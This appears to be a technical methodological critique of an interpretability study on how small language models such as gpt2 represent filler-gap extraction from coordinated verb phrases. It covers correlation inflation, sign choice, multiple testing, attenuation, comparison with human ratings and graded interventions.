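| Qwen2-0.5b | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

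This direction does not measure degree. It gives "looked down and saw" and "ran out and got" the same position, although gpt2's scores for them are 6.75 and 2.99. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can favour such directions because a wider gap between the training classes lets the intervention change the output more.

Adding the other 17 conjuncts lowers the correlation less than one might expect. Suppose their positions have no relation to their scores, their averages on both measures lie midway between the two classes, and their standard deviations are half those of the sixteen. Write s_x and s_y for the standard deviations of the sixteen conjuncts' positions and scores. The numerator of r is then 16 × 0.925 × s_x × s_y, to which the 17 add nothing. They add 17 × (s_x/2)² = 4.25s_x² to the first sum of squares in the denominator, which brings it to 20.25s_x², and the second sum grows in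 the same way. So

r = (16 × 0.925) / 20.25 = 0.73

The direction is useless for ranking the 17 intermediate conjuncts, although a correlation of 0.73 over 33 items would usually look like strong support for a graded mechanism. This result depends on how widely the 17 conjuncts vary.

| Spread of the 17, relative to the sixteen | r among the 17 | r among all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0 | 0.87 |
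| One third | 0 | 0.83 |
| One half | 0 | 0.73 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.45 |

In gpt2 the sixteen scores have a standard deviation of 2.52. Half of that, 1.26, would put most of the other scores between about 0.4 and 5.4. That seems a reasonable guess for a set that includes the intermediate cases, though the true spread may differ between positions and scores.

A similar problem arises in psychology studies that recruit only people with very high or very low scores, such as the most and least depressed quarters of a group. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, explains that this sampling makes a linear relationship easier to detect for a given number of participants, but usually inflates r. It also makes a curved relationship almost impossible to see, because people with middling scores are missing.

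Boguraev and Mahowald measure conjuncts in the middle of the range as well as at the extremes, so theirs is not strictly an extreme groups design. But they train on the extreme conjuncts and also include them in the test, which gives those conjuncts a large influence on the result.

However, *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* points out that selecting extreme cases inflates correlations that already exist, while a true correlation of zero stays at zero on average. If the direction were drawn at random, without using the labels, the sixteen conjuncts' positions would not systematically line up with their scores. The correlation of 0.73 arises because training on the labels ties position to class, and the wide gap between the classes makes that relationship affect the correlation more than any pattern among the middle scores.

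### Testing the intermediate conjuncts alone

The simplest remedy is to report the correlation for the 17 conjuncts that no seed trained on. In the example with unrelated positions, r would fall from 0.73 to 0. Boguraev and Mahowald don't report this correlation, although doing so would require no new runs of the model.

With 17 conjuncts, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, compared with about 0.34 with 33. These thresholds come from the formula t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), where n is the number of conjuncts. The value of t must exceed 2.13 for 17 conjuncts and 2.04 for 33. The higher threshold makes chance findings less likely to pass, but a good direction can also fail to meet it.

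A faithful direction will usually have a lower correlation among intermediate conjuncts simply because their scores vary less. Suppose position equals score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Among the sixteen clear conjuncts, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2.52, r would be

2.52 / √(2.52² + 2²) = 0.78

Among the intermediate items, with a standard deviation of 1.26, the correlation would be 0.53, even though the relationship and the amount of error are the same. A sample of 17 such items would pass the 0.48 threshold only about 60 per cent of the time. If the observed correlation were 0.53, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.81. A low correlation among the intermediate items would therefore be weak evidence against the direction.

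The slope is easier to compare across groups. As Preacher notes, choosing cases by their extreme scores inflates r but doesn't bias the slope of the line that predicts the other measure from those scores. For gpt2, a line through the two class averages, with positions of 0 and 1, predicts

position = (score − 0.58) / 4.67

A conjunct with a score of 2.92 should then have a position of about 0.5. If intermediate conjuncts scatter around this line, position changes with score at the same rate in the middle of the range as at the ends. If a line fitted to the 17 conjuncts is nearly flat, the class difference accounts for most of the overall correlation. A steep jump in the middle would suggest that the direction acts more like a yes/no gate.

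The sixteen clear conjuncts also contain evidence about degrees that DAS does not use, since it has only two labels. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) criticise coding people as "high" or "low" because it discards the differences within each group. In gpt2 the differences within a group are large, with the acceptable conjuncts ranging from 2.99 to 6.75.

A researcher could subtract the class averages from each conjunct's position and score, then correlate the residuals. A direction that encodes only class would have no variation left to correlate. With sixteen conjuncts in two classes, the correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The training objective contains no information about degrees, so the test can also include conjuncts used for training.

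Conjuncts can also land in the middle because the direction has overfitted. If it relies on peculiarities of the twelve training conjuncts, it will push those twelve to the ends and leave other phrases, which lack those peculiarities, near the midpoint. Intermediate conjuncts would then appear to be in the right place.

The four held-out clear cases help to tell the difference. If "sat back and enjoyed" stays near the extractable end in seeds where it is held out, while intermediate conjuncts fall in the middle, overfitting is a poor explanation for their position. If the held-out clear cases also fall near the midpoint, the direction places unfamiliar phrases there regardless of their acceptability. The large effects on held-out conjuncts at gpt2's layer 6 suggest that clear cases remain well separated at that site, but a plot with separate colours for training, held-out and intermediate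 conjuncts would show this directly.

### Rank correlation

Pearson's r measures how closely the points fit a straight line, but a faithful direction need not produce a linear relationship. The layers after the intervention transform the activation non-linearly, so equal steps along the direction may produce unequal changes in the score. If five conjuncts have positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and scores 0.5, 0.7, 1.2, 3.5 and 6.5, r is 0.92 even though the score rises with every increase in position. Spearman's rank correlation, which is r computed on the ranks of the values, is 1.00.

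Ranks also limit the influence of a single extreme conjunct, but the two classes can still produce a high correlation on their own. If the 17 intermediate conjuncts all lie between the classes on both measures, and the order within each of the three groups is random, the expected rank correlation is 0.84. The ranks run from 1 to 33, and their squared deviations from the average rank of 17 add up to 2,992. The eight unacceptable conjuncts have an average rank of 4.5 and the eight acceptable ones 29.5, so both averages are 12.5 from the overall average. Differences between groups therefore account for 16 × 12.5² = 2,500 of the total, and 2,500 / 2,992 = 0.84.

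The real groups probably overlap more than this, since "ran out and got" scores only 2.99 in gpt2 and some intermediate conjuncts may score higher. But the calculation shows that a direction can reach 0.84 by only sorting conjuncts into three broad groups. Such sorting would still satisfy the premise that intermediate conjuncts lie between the extremes, though it would not show that the direction distinguishes one intermediate conjunct from another.

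Both r and the rank correlation are useful for the 17 alone. If the rank correlation is high and r is lower, the relationship is probably curved. If r is high and the rank correlation is low, one or two conjuncts may be causing the high r, and a scatter plot will show which.

### The sign of a direction

The direction that DAS learns could equally well point the other way. Replacing a with −a in the interchange formula reverses both dot products and the direction of movement:

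(s·(−a) − b·(−a))(−a) = (s·a − b·a)a

The intervention is the same for a and −a, so both have the same loss and the search can return either. "Looked down and saw" may therefore fall at the positive end with one seed and at the negative end with the next. Boguraev and Mahowald take the absolute values of the correlations before averaging them, because otherwise a value of 0.8 from one seed could cancel a value of −0.8 from another.

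Taking the absolute value of the correlation does little harm across all 33 conjuncts, because the two classes are so far apart that the sign is rarely in doubt. The problem is serious for the 17 alone. If position and score are unrelated, the absolute correlation for 17 conjuncts will still average about 0.2, whereas the signed correlation would average zero.

Suppose the researcher orients each direction so that extractable training conjuncts have higher positions, and the five seeds then give correlations of 0.31, −0.28, 0.25, −0.35 and 0.11 among the intermediate conjuncts. The average absolute value is 0.26, which might look like a modest success, but the signed average is 0.01. Taking absolute values hides the failure in two of the seeds, where the intermediate conjuncts run in the opposite order from the classes used to train the direction.

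Researchers can avoid this by fixing the sign on the training conjuncts. They subtract the average position of the six unextractable conjuncts from that of the six extractable ones, and reverse the direction if the result is negative. Only a positive correlation on the remaining conjuncts then counts as success. This justifies a one-sided test, which lowers the correlation needed for significance at the 5 per cent level with 17 conjuncts from 0.48 to about 0.41.

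Boguraev and Mahowald already use the sign of the correlation with wh-licensing to orient their directions when they project the Gutenberg text. The clear conjuncts will nearly always determine that sign, so the orientation should match the training classes. Using only the training conjuncts would keep the test conjuncts from influencing a choice that affects their own score.

Averaging over five seeds does not give five independent tests. The seeds produce different directions, but all of them use the same 17 intermediate conjuncts with the same scores. If transitive first verbs happen to be common among the low-scoring conjuncts, that coincidence can strengthen the correlation for every seed. New conjuncts would provide more independent evidence than additional seeds.

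### Searching many layers and positions

The thresholds of 0.34 and 0.48 apply to a single correlation that a researcher chose in advance. If the researcher instead tested all of the roughly 150 combinations of layer, component and position in gpt2, about seven or eight would pass at the 5 per cent level by chance. If the combinations were independent, the probability that at least one passed would be over 99.9 per cent.

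*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this on a BERT language model with random weights. The paper takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found "active" regions in a dead fish because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they searched. The new experiment ran 300 film-review sentences through the model and correlated many individual components in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant before correction, although the model had learned nothing about reviews. According to the paper, they would probably not survive a standard correction.

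The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 150 tests, the threshold for r rises to about 0.59 for 33 conjuncts and 0.77 for 17. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so tend to give similar correlations.

A permutation test accounts for the similarity between sites. The researcher shuffles the wh-licensing scores among the 17 intermediate conjuncts, recomputes the correlation at all 150 sites, and records the highest. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best site's correlation usually is by chance. Every shuffle reuses the stored positions, so the test takes very little compute. The researcher has to shuffle only within the 17, because moving scores between the clear classes would also destroy the class difference and make almost any trained direction look strong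 by comparison.

The correction matters most for claims about one selected site, such as gpt2's layer 6 at "and". Boguraev and Mahowald also make a broader claim, that correlations are high across positions, and picking the best of 150 noisy values could not produce that pattern. But agreement among the sites isn't 150 separate confirmations. If one property of "looked down" predicts the score and the model carries it through many layers and tokens, directions at all of those sites can capture it. Passing a strict correction would rule out chance but not this explanation.

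### Averages that hide two states

Averaging over sentences can make a yes/no gate look graded, and can even produce a perfect correlation between position and behaviour. In the invented example below, a sentence has a position of 1 and a wh-licensing score of 6.5 when the gate is open, and a position of 0 and a score of 0.5 when it is closed. The four conjuncts differ only in how often the gate opens.

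| Conjunct | Sentences with the gate open | Average position | Average wh-licensing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| B | 60 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| C | 40 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the averages is exactly 1, but no sentence has an intermediate position or score. Error bars around the averages wouldn't show this, because 100 sentences are enough to estimate the average of a mixture precisely. For conjunct B, the standard deviation across sentences is 0.49, but the standard error of the average is only 0.05.

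Neuroscientists have faced this problem in recordings from monkeys making decisions. The average firing rate of some neurons in the parietal cortex appears to rise or fall gradually during a decision, which researchers commonly took as a sign of evidence accumulating toward a threshold. Latimer, Yates and colleagues, in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, point out that a neuron's firing rate could instead jump suddenly on each trial, and that jumps at different times would average into a smooth ramp. They therefore examined the trials one by one. Others have since defended gradual accumulation using recordings from many neurons at once, so a smooth average doesn't always hide steps.

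Single-trial analysis is easier in a language model because researchers can compute every position without measurement noise. They can first check the standard deviation across sentences. On a scale with ends at 0 and 1, a conjunct whose position averages 0.5 should have a standard deviation near 0.5 if it switches between the two ends, and a much smaller one if it is consistently intermediate. A histogram would also show cases between these two, such as a gate that opens partway.

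The sentences for one conjunct differ only in their opening words and subject, so a mixture would require the gate to respond to differences like that between "I know what she" and "We heard what he". This seems less likely than a mixture across people or across moments in time, but gpt2 is a small model and may be sensitive to such details.

Comparing position with score sentence by sentence would test more than whether a gate is present. All 100 sentences for "ran out and got" have the same two verbs and event structure, so if those with higher positions also have higher wh-licensing scores, the transitivity of the first verb can't explain it. The correlation between sentences would probably be much lower than the one between averages, because averaging removes variation among sentences. For example, if this variation doubled the variance of both measures without adding any shared pattern,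 a correlation of 0.9 between averages would become 0.45 between sentences. Even a weak correlation within conjuncts could be informative if it appeared in most of the 33.

### What other measures would score

A correlation of 0.8 would mean more if a simple word count or an irrelevant direction scored 0.3 than if it also scored 0.8. Boguraev and Mahowald subtract a control from the causal effect but report no such baseline for the correlation. Their classifier based on word vectors doesn't provide one, because it tests only whether a conjunct belongs to the extractable class.

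A simple measure of transitivity, which requires no language model, assigns a conjunct 1 if its first verb has no object and 0 if it has one. Among the sixteen clear conjuncts, this matches the class exactly, so its correlation with wh-licensing is 0.93 in all three models. If half of the other 17 had an object after the first verb, unrelated to their scores, the correlation over all 33 would still be about 0.57, assuming again that their scores vary half as much. It may be higher, because Boguraev and Mahowald note that many of the more acceptable conjuncts begin with an intransitive verb. Anyone with the list of conjuncts could calculate the actual correlation in a few minutes.

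A stronger test uses the same transitivity measure as a control. The researcher predicts both position and score from transitivity, subtracts the predictions, and correlates the residuals. If the correlation disappears among the 17, position doesn't help predict the score once transitivity is known. If it persists, transitivity can't fully explain the correlation, although other properties of the words still could.

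The existing control interventions with flipped labels offer another baseline. Boguraev and Mahowald subtract the controls' causal effect but don't report how well position in the control subspaces correlates with graded behaviour. That correlation could be high, because a direction trained on flipped labels also has to separate the classes.

In the linear example with a class difference of v = (12, 5) and a steering direction of g = (0, 1), the original direction separates the classes by 10.8 units and the control direction separates them by 7.2. Pearson's r does not depend on scale. If the conjuncts within each class have nearly the same position, both directions therefore have the same absolute correlation of about 0.93 on the clear conjuncts, although the control was trained to have the opposite effect on the output.

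The control direction could therefore score almost as well as the original over all 33 conjuncts, so a comparison limited to the 17 would be more informative. If only the original direction ranks the 17 correctly, the ranking has some connection to the output specified by the original labels. If both directions do, the ranking comes from a difference between the phrases that is present whichever output the search is optimized for.

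A probe would show how far the information can simply be read from the model's representations. The one used by Li and Kim (2026) in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* would suit this purpose. They take the difference between the mean representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a direction, and classify new sentences by their position along it. They apply this probe to 25 models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, and find that grammaticality is readable in a wide range of them.

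For the coordinated phrases, the same subtraction would use the six extractable and six unextractable training conjuncts. If the resulting direction ranked the 17 as well as the DAS direction did, the correlation would not be evidence that DAS had found anything a probe could not. Evidence that the model uses the direction would then have to come from the causal effect.

Li and Kim also build a null distribution by refitting the probe on shuffled labels. They repeat both versions 100 times on different samples and count a probe as successful only if its accuracy is significantly higher than the shuffled version's and at least 5 percentage points above it. For the coordinated phrases, the shuffling would have to move whole conjuncts between the classes. Shuffling individual sentences would give "looked down and saw" both labels about equally often, making the task nearly impossible and the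 baseline too easy to beat.

There are 924 ways to label six of twelve conjuncts as extractable, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that as few as 20 random draws can support a test at the 5 per cent level, because the smallest attainable p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. Twenty runs at five seconds each would take less than two minutes for one seed at one gpt2 site. The paper also recommends repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. An untrained gpt2 does not usefully predict gaps, so researchers would compare its subspace positions with the trained model's wh-licensing scores. Any correlation would come from the words themselves and from how a random network mixes them.

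Li and Kim use another control that applies to the high early correlations in Pythia and Qwen2. They test their probe on the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical. The grammatical and ungrammatical versions may already differ in wording there, but both could still continue grammatically, so a probe for grammaticality should not be able to tell them apart. On individual datasets, the probe's accuracy at that token stayed between 2.62 points below the shuffled baseline and 1.65 points above it.

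The first verb of a coordinated phrase also leaves the outcome open. "What she baked" and "what she looked" can both still lead to acceptable questions, such as "what she baked for the party" and "what she looked for". If positions along a direction at that token already order the conjuncts by their eventual scores, the order must come from information about the verb that predicts how the phrase will turn out. The model could compute this information to prepare for a gap, or the order could follow from differences between the verbs that it uses for something else. Comparing several conjuncts that begin with the same verb but differ in extractability would separate these possibilities at the later tokens, where a direction for extraction should start to distinguish them.

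## Model probabilities or human ratings as the behavioural measure

A claim that a model uses a direction to control extraction has to be tested against the model's own behaviour, including its mistakes. A match between positions on the direction and human ratings supports a different claim, that something inside the model orders the phrases as people do, and either claim could be true without the other.

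People and gpt2 rank two of the training conjuncts in opposite orders. People rate "ran out and got" 5.89 and "sat back and enjoyed" 5.00, but gpt2's wh-licensing scores for them are 2.99 and 5.99 respectively. A direction that gpt2 uses for extraction should place "sat back and enjoyed" nearer the extractable end, unless another part of gpt2 accounts for its preference, while a direction that resembles human judgment should reverse that order.

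### How closely language models match people

Boguraev and Mahowald first checked whether language models behave like people on these sentences. For 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, they computed each conjunct's mean wh-licensing score from 400 minimal pairs. Across the 33 conjuncts, the correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model.

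Even the lowest of these correlations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimates are imprecise because there are only 33 conjuncts. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.75 for the lowest and 0.63 to 0.90 for the highest, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

Noise in the ratings explains little of the disagreement. Suppose 20 people rate each item, their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the 17 intermediate conjuncts vary half as much as the 16 clear ones. Noise would then lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.97. Either the models rank some conjuncts differently from people, or the wh-licensing score doesn't fully measure the models' preferences.

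The score does control for one common problem, which is that some messages are likelier than others. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on how likely its message is as well as on whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. When two sentences had nearly the same meaning, the difference in their log probabilities tracked the difference in their human ratings. In English, this relationship weakened as the meanings diverged.

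The wh-licensing score is a difference of this kind, comparing a "what" sentence with the matching "that" sentence, but the human measure is the rating of the question alone. The drop in rating from the plain sentence to the question would be a closer counterpart, and Fergus and colleagues collected both ratings. Using it would probably change the correlations little, since people find nearly all the plain sentences natural.

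### Positions that match people better than the model

In an appendix, Boguraev and Mahowald correlate each conjunct's position on the blocking direction with its human rating. They report extremely strong correlations at most token positions, notably higher than the correlations with the model's own wh-licensing scores. They call the result preliminary and don't investigate it further.

The appendix makes this comparison with an earlier figure instead of the one that plots the blocking direction's correlations with wh-licensing. The reference may be a mistake, but if the two compared figures show different directions, the difference in their correlations could come from the directions as well as from the behavioural measures. The blocking-direction figure is the right baseline, and Boguraev and Mahowald describe its correlations as high across positions too.

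The gap would also have to be fairly large to be convincing. Suppose position correlates at 0.90 with human ratings and 0.80 with wh-licensing, and the two measures correlate at 0.70 with each other. For 33 conjuncts, Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives t = 1.82, below the 2.04 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. A gap that appears at many tokens isn't much stronger evidence, because the conjuncts and ratings are the same at every token.

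If the gap is real, it poses a difficulty for the argument from graded behaviour. The search selected the direction for its effect on the model's output, so positions along it should follow that output at least as closely as they follow human ratings, which the search did not use.

### What two continuations leave out

The wh-licensing score may measure the model's preference poorly because it uses only the probabilities of a full stop and the beginning of an object. Other continuations also leave a gap, as in "what she looked down and saw yesterday". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a full stop and 0.4 to words like "yesterday", "in" and "when" after one conjunct, but 0.4 and 0.1 after another. The total probability of a gap is higher after the first conjunct (0.6 against 0.5), but the probability of a full stop is higher after the second. The comparison with "that" corrects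 this only if the full stop accounts for the same share of the gap continuations in both sentences.

Combining the four surprisals can also hide how much each half of the score contributes. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019), a study of filler-gap dependencies in recurrent networks, treats the two halves separately because one may account for nearly all of the total. A score of 4 could mean that "what" makes an object much more surprising but barely affects the full stop, or the reverse. Fergus and colleagues' participants judged only questions with a gap, so their ratings correspond more closely to the half that measures the full stop. Correlating position with each half separately would show whether the half that measures the object weakens the match.

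How researchers measure a model's preferences can greatly affect how closely they appear to match people's. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examines general statements such as "birds fly" in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A measure based on sentence probability correlated with people's acceptability judgments at 0.39 to 0.46, while the same models' answers to questions about acceptability correlated at 0.51 to 0.84. gpt2 may be too small to answer such questions sensibly, but its probabilities could similarly understate its agreement with people.

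However, the search for the blocking direction used the same kinds of continuation as the score, a full stop and "the", so the direction should share the score's limitations and follow it closely. But the search used only sentences with "what". Position along the direction may therefore follow the odds of a full stop in those sentences better than it follows the full wh-licensing score. Researchers could check this with surprisals they have already computed.

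### Attenuation

Measurement error lowers a correlation, and statisticians call this attenuation. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose a direction's positions have a reliability of 0.95 and a true correlation of 0.90 with the model's preference for a gap. If the wh-licensing score measures that preference with a reliability of 0.60, the observed correlation will be 0.90 × √(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.68. Suppose the direction's true correlation with human judgment is only 0.80, but the ratings have a reliability of 0.90. The observed correlation will be 0.80 × √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.74. The direction then appears to match people better, although it really matches the model better. With the other figures unchanged,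 this happens whenever the score's reliability is below about 0.71.

The ratings are probably reliable. Dillon and Wagers (2019), in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory*, say that common methods of collecting acceptability judgments generally give similar results when repeated. They cite the comparison of methods in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018).

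The score's reliability is harder to judge. Splitting the 400 pairs for each conjunct into two halves and correlating the resulting scores would probably give a value near 1, because both halves use the same continuations and so share any error that comes from that choice. Recomputing the score with different continuations, such as "yesterday" for the gap and "a" for the object, and correlating the two versions would give a better estimate. Attenuation could explain the appendix result if that correlation were only 0.6, but it would explain very little if the correlation were 0.95.

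### Training items chosen for agreement

Boguraev and Mahowald chose the sixteen training conjuncts partly because people and models agreed on them. Across these conjuncts, human ratings correlate with wh-licensing at 0.91 in gpt2 and 0.94 in both pythia-410m-deduped and Qwen2-0.5b. Nearly all of this agreement comes from the difference between the acceptable and unacceptable classes. In gpt2, the correlation is 0.09 within the acceptable class and 0.00 within the unacceptable one. Training the search on class labels therefore can't make it follow gpt2's probabilities rather than human ratings.

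The choice also favours the human ratings in the later comparison. The ratings form two groups, with averages of 5.85 and 2.19, and vary little within each, while gpt2's scores vary more within each class. A direction that encodes only the class would correlate at 0.93 with gpt2's scores and at 0.98 with the ratings. It would appear to match people better than it matches gpt2, even though it doesn't distinguish between conjuncts in the same class.

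The other 17 conjuncts may reduce this advantage but won't necessarily remove it. In the earlier example, where their positions had no relation to gpt2's scores, the correlation over all 33 was 0.73. On the same assumptions, the correlation with human ratings would be about 0.77. So part of the appendix result could come from how the two sets of numbers are distributed. Comparing the two correlations among the 17 alone would address this problem, as it would the inflation caused by extreme groups.

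### Information that the output uses less

The direction may also encode verb properties, such as transitivity, that affect people's judgments more than the model's output. Fergus and colleagues divided their 46 items into 18 whose first verb phrase has no object, 12 with a bare plural object such as "cookies", and 16 whose object has a determiner, as in "won a prize". This classification predicted ratings of the questions but not of the plain sentences. A direction that mainly encoded these distinctions could match human ratings well even if they had little effect on gpt2's prediction of a full stop.

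The strong correlations at early tokens fit this explanation. Correlations at tokens up to "and" can reflect only properties of the first verb phrase that help predict how people will rate the whole question.

Larger models contain information about acceptability that their probabilities reflect poorly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probes distinguished acceptable from unacceptable sentences on human-labelled benchmarks better than sentence probability did. The probes' scores had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 with sentence probability, so the probes weren't simply recovering it.

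The same may not hold for gpt2. Li and Kim compared their probe with probability on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probe did substantially worse than probability in small models and generally better in larger ones. It trailed by as much as 13.4 percentage points in one model and led by 6.9 points in another. Boguraev and Mahowald trained interventions in three models, all with about half a billion parameters or fewer, and at that size output probability would usually be the better guide.

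Researchers could test the explanation with the three correlations already described. If position relates to gpt2's scores only through properties that also drive human ratings, the correlation between position and scores should be roughly the product of the other two. For example, if position and ratings correlate at 0.90 and ratings and scores at 0.70, position and scores should correlate at about 0.63. A correlation of 0.80 instead would suggest that position also carries information about gpt2's own behaviour, provided the ratings are reliable.

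### Human-like internal layers

Boguraev and Mahowald connect the appendix result to earlier evidence that the internal states of language models resemble human processing. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested this in 21 models. They converted each layer's activations into next-word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers, and used those probabilities to compute surprisal. They then measured how much this surprisal improved predictions of human data over predictions from word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the preceding words alone.

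The best layer depended on the human measure and was often not the last. On one collection of stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of reading times about three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth (23.6 against 7.1, in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood). The order reversed for the Maze task, in which people choose which of two words continues the sentence, with an improvement of 1.6 from the early layers and 31.8 from the late ones.

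An acceptability rating is probably more like the Maze task than like ordinary reading, since people give it after considering the whole question. If so, late layers should match ratings best, and there is less reason to expect earlier layers to match people better than the output does. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a follow-up study consistent with this, in which deeper layers better captured the difficulty of syntactically challenging constructions. Kuribayashi and colleagues did not test acceptability ratings or learned directions. Their results show that a model's final output can obscure human-like information, but it doesn't follow that a direction for extraction will match people better than it matches the model.

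### Ratings of a different sentence

The human ratings are for direct questions, while the models processed embedded ones. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that the change could affect sentence structure but expect the effect to be minimal.

The change could matter. Fergus and colleagues attribute low ratings partly to a clash between "and" and a question, but "I know what she baked cookies and won" is a statement, so the clash may be weaker. After verbs such as "saw", the "what" clause may be a kind of relative clause rather than a question, since "I saw what she looked down and saw" can mean that I saw the same thing she did. Fergus and colleagues say they haven't tested relative clauses, and note that other researchers expect them to behave differently from questions.

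Context also affects ratings of these questions. The mean rating rose by about half a point when participants first read a negated version of the plain sentence, such as "She didn't wake up and think of a great solution".

If embedding shifted every conjunct's rating by half a point, the correlations would stay the same, but uneven shifts would change them. Suppose the shifts are unrelated to the original ratings and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The old and new ratings would still correlate at 0.97 among the 16 clear conjuncts. Among the other 17, the correlation would be 0.88 if their ratings vary half as much.

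This mismatch could partly explain why the 25 models don't agree more closely with people. It doesn't explain the appendix result well, because the positions also come from embedded sentences, so the mismatch should weaken their correlation with the ratings too. Collecting twenty ratings for each of the 33 embedded questions would take only 660 judgments. Researchers could also run the models on the original direct questions, with a question mark instead of the full stop.

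## Partial interventions and transfer between constructions

If a conjunct's position on a direction controls how strongly a model expects a gap, moving the conjunct partway toward another conjunct's position should change the expectation partway. An intervention tests this by changing the position while the phrase stays the same. The correlation between position and wh-licensing doesn't, because the phrases it compares also differ in meaning, frequency and verb type, any of which could affect their scores.

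### Comparing two slopes

Researchers can run the test with the interchange they already use:

1. Choose a base conjunct and a source conjunct.
2. Copy the position from the source's "what" sentence to the base's "what" sentence, and from the source's "that" sentence to the base's "that" sentence.
3. Recompute the base's wh-licensing score from the four altered surprisals.
4. Repeat this for other pairs, and fit a line that predicts the change in score from the change in position.
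5. Divide the slope of this line by the natural slope, which is how fast the score rises with position across conjuncts when the model runs normally.

Because the "that" sentences are altered too, the effect of a direction that makes full stops more likely everywhere cancels out of the score.

The following example is hypothetical, except for gpt2's average scores of 0.58 for the unextractable class and 5.25 for the extractable class. If the classes have average positions of 0 and 1 respectively, the natural slope is 4.67 points per unit. Suppose a researcher moves an unextractable conjunct from position 0 in four steps.

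| New position | Change predicted by the natural slope | Change after the intervention (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 2.34 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 3.50 | 1.1 |
| 1.00 | 4.67 | 1.5 |

A line through zero has a slope of 1.48, which is 0.32 times the natural slope. The direction controls the behaviour by degrees but carries only about a third of the difference between the classes. The correlation between position and score could still be close to 1.

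The missing two thirds of the effect would not necessarily be evidence against the direction. If the intervention takes place at "and", gpt2 still processes "won" afterwards and can still get information from "baked" and "cookies" through attention. A fairer benchmark is the effect of copying the whole activation at the same layer and token. If that raises the score by 2 points, the direction accounts for three quarters of that effect.

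A ratio well above 1 is more suspicious. In the earlier linear example, intervening on the DAS direction raised the log odds by 9, while intervening on the whole activation raised them by only 5, so the intervention's slope was 1.8 times the natural one.

Testing many source conjuncts adds limited evidence, because a one-dimensional interchange takes only the source's position along that dimension. Two sources with the same position therefore have identical effects on a given base. If the effect always increases with position, the sources will rank the same by effect as by position, which repeats the observational correlation. The new evidence is the size of the slope and the shape of the response, such as whether the score rises gradually or jumps at one point.

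Boguraev and Mahowald report an average ODDS of 5.03 for gpt2's layer 6 site, but dividing this by 4.67 wouldn't give the ratio, because their figure measures the odds of a full stop against "the" in "what" sentences only, after subtracting a control. The natural comparison is with the difference in the same log odds between an extractable and an unextractable conjunct without an intervention.

### Moving an internal value by degrees

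Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, also varied internal values in this way, for facts such as a person's year of birth or a town's population. For each property, they collected Llama 2's activations for 1,000 well-known people or places and used a form of regression to find directions along which the activations varied with the model's answers. They then added multiples of each direction to the activations for 100 new people or places, in 80 steps covering the range seen in the original sample.

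Asked when Karl Popper was born, the 13-billion-parameter model normally answers 1902. As the researchers increased the edit along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. The rank correlation between the size of the edit and the year was 0.98, although this direction ranked only fifth among those the regression found. Along the top direction, which was most closely related to the answers, the rank correlation was 0.91, and negative edits produced 1619 before the answer rose back to 1888.

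Across the 100 test cases, the rank correlation averaged 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for year of birth, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation had the highest correlation even though it was the hardest property to predict from the activations, with the regression explaining 43 per cent of its variance, compared with at least 79 per cent for each of the others. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well researchers can control a value in the model.

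Rank correlation can also be high when the edited answers are implausible. The model gives the population of the German town of Zittau as 40,000. Small edits along the top population direction raised this to 1.3 billion and larger ones to 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The rank correlation was again 0.98, because the answers rose in the right order. Comparing slopes would have exposed the problem, since towns whose positions along the direction differ by this much don't normally differ in population by billions.

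The edits also affected properties they did not target. Changing the year of birth shifted the year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68, which may be appropriate since the two are related in real life. But in the smaller Llama 2 model, edits affected unrelated properties almost as consistently as the intended one (0.53 against 0.65 on average). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model may use one general scale from small to large for several properties.

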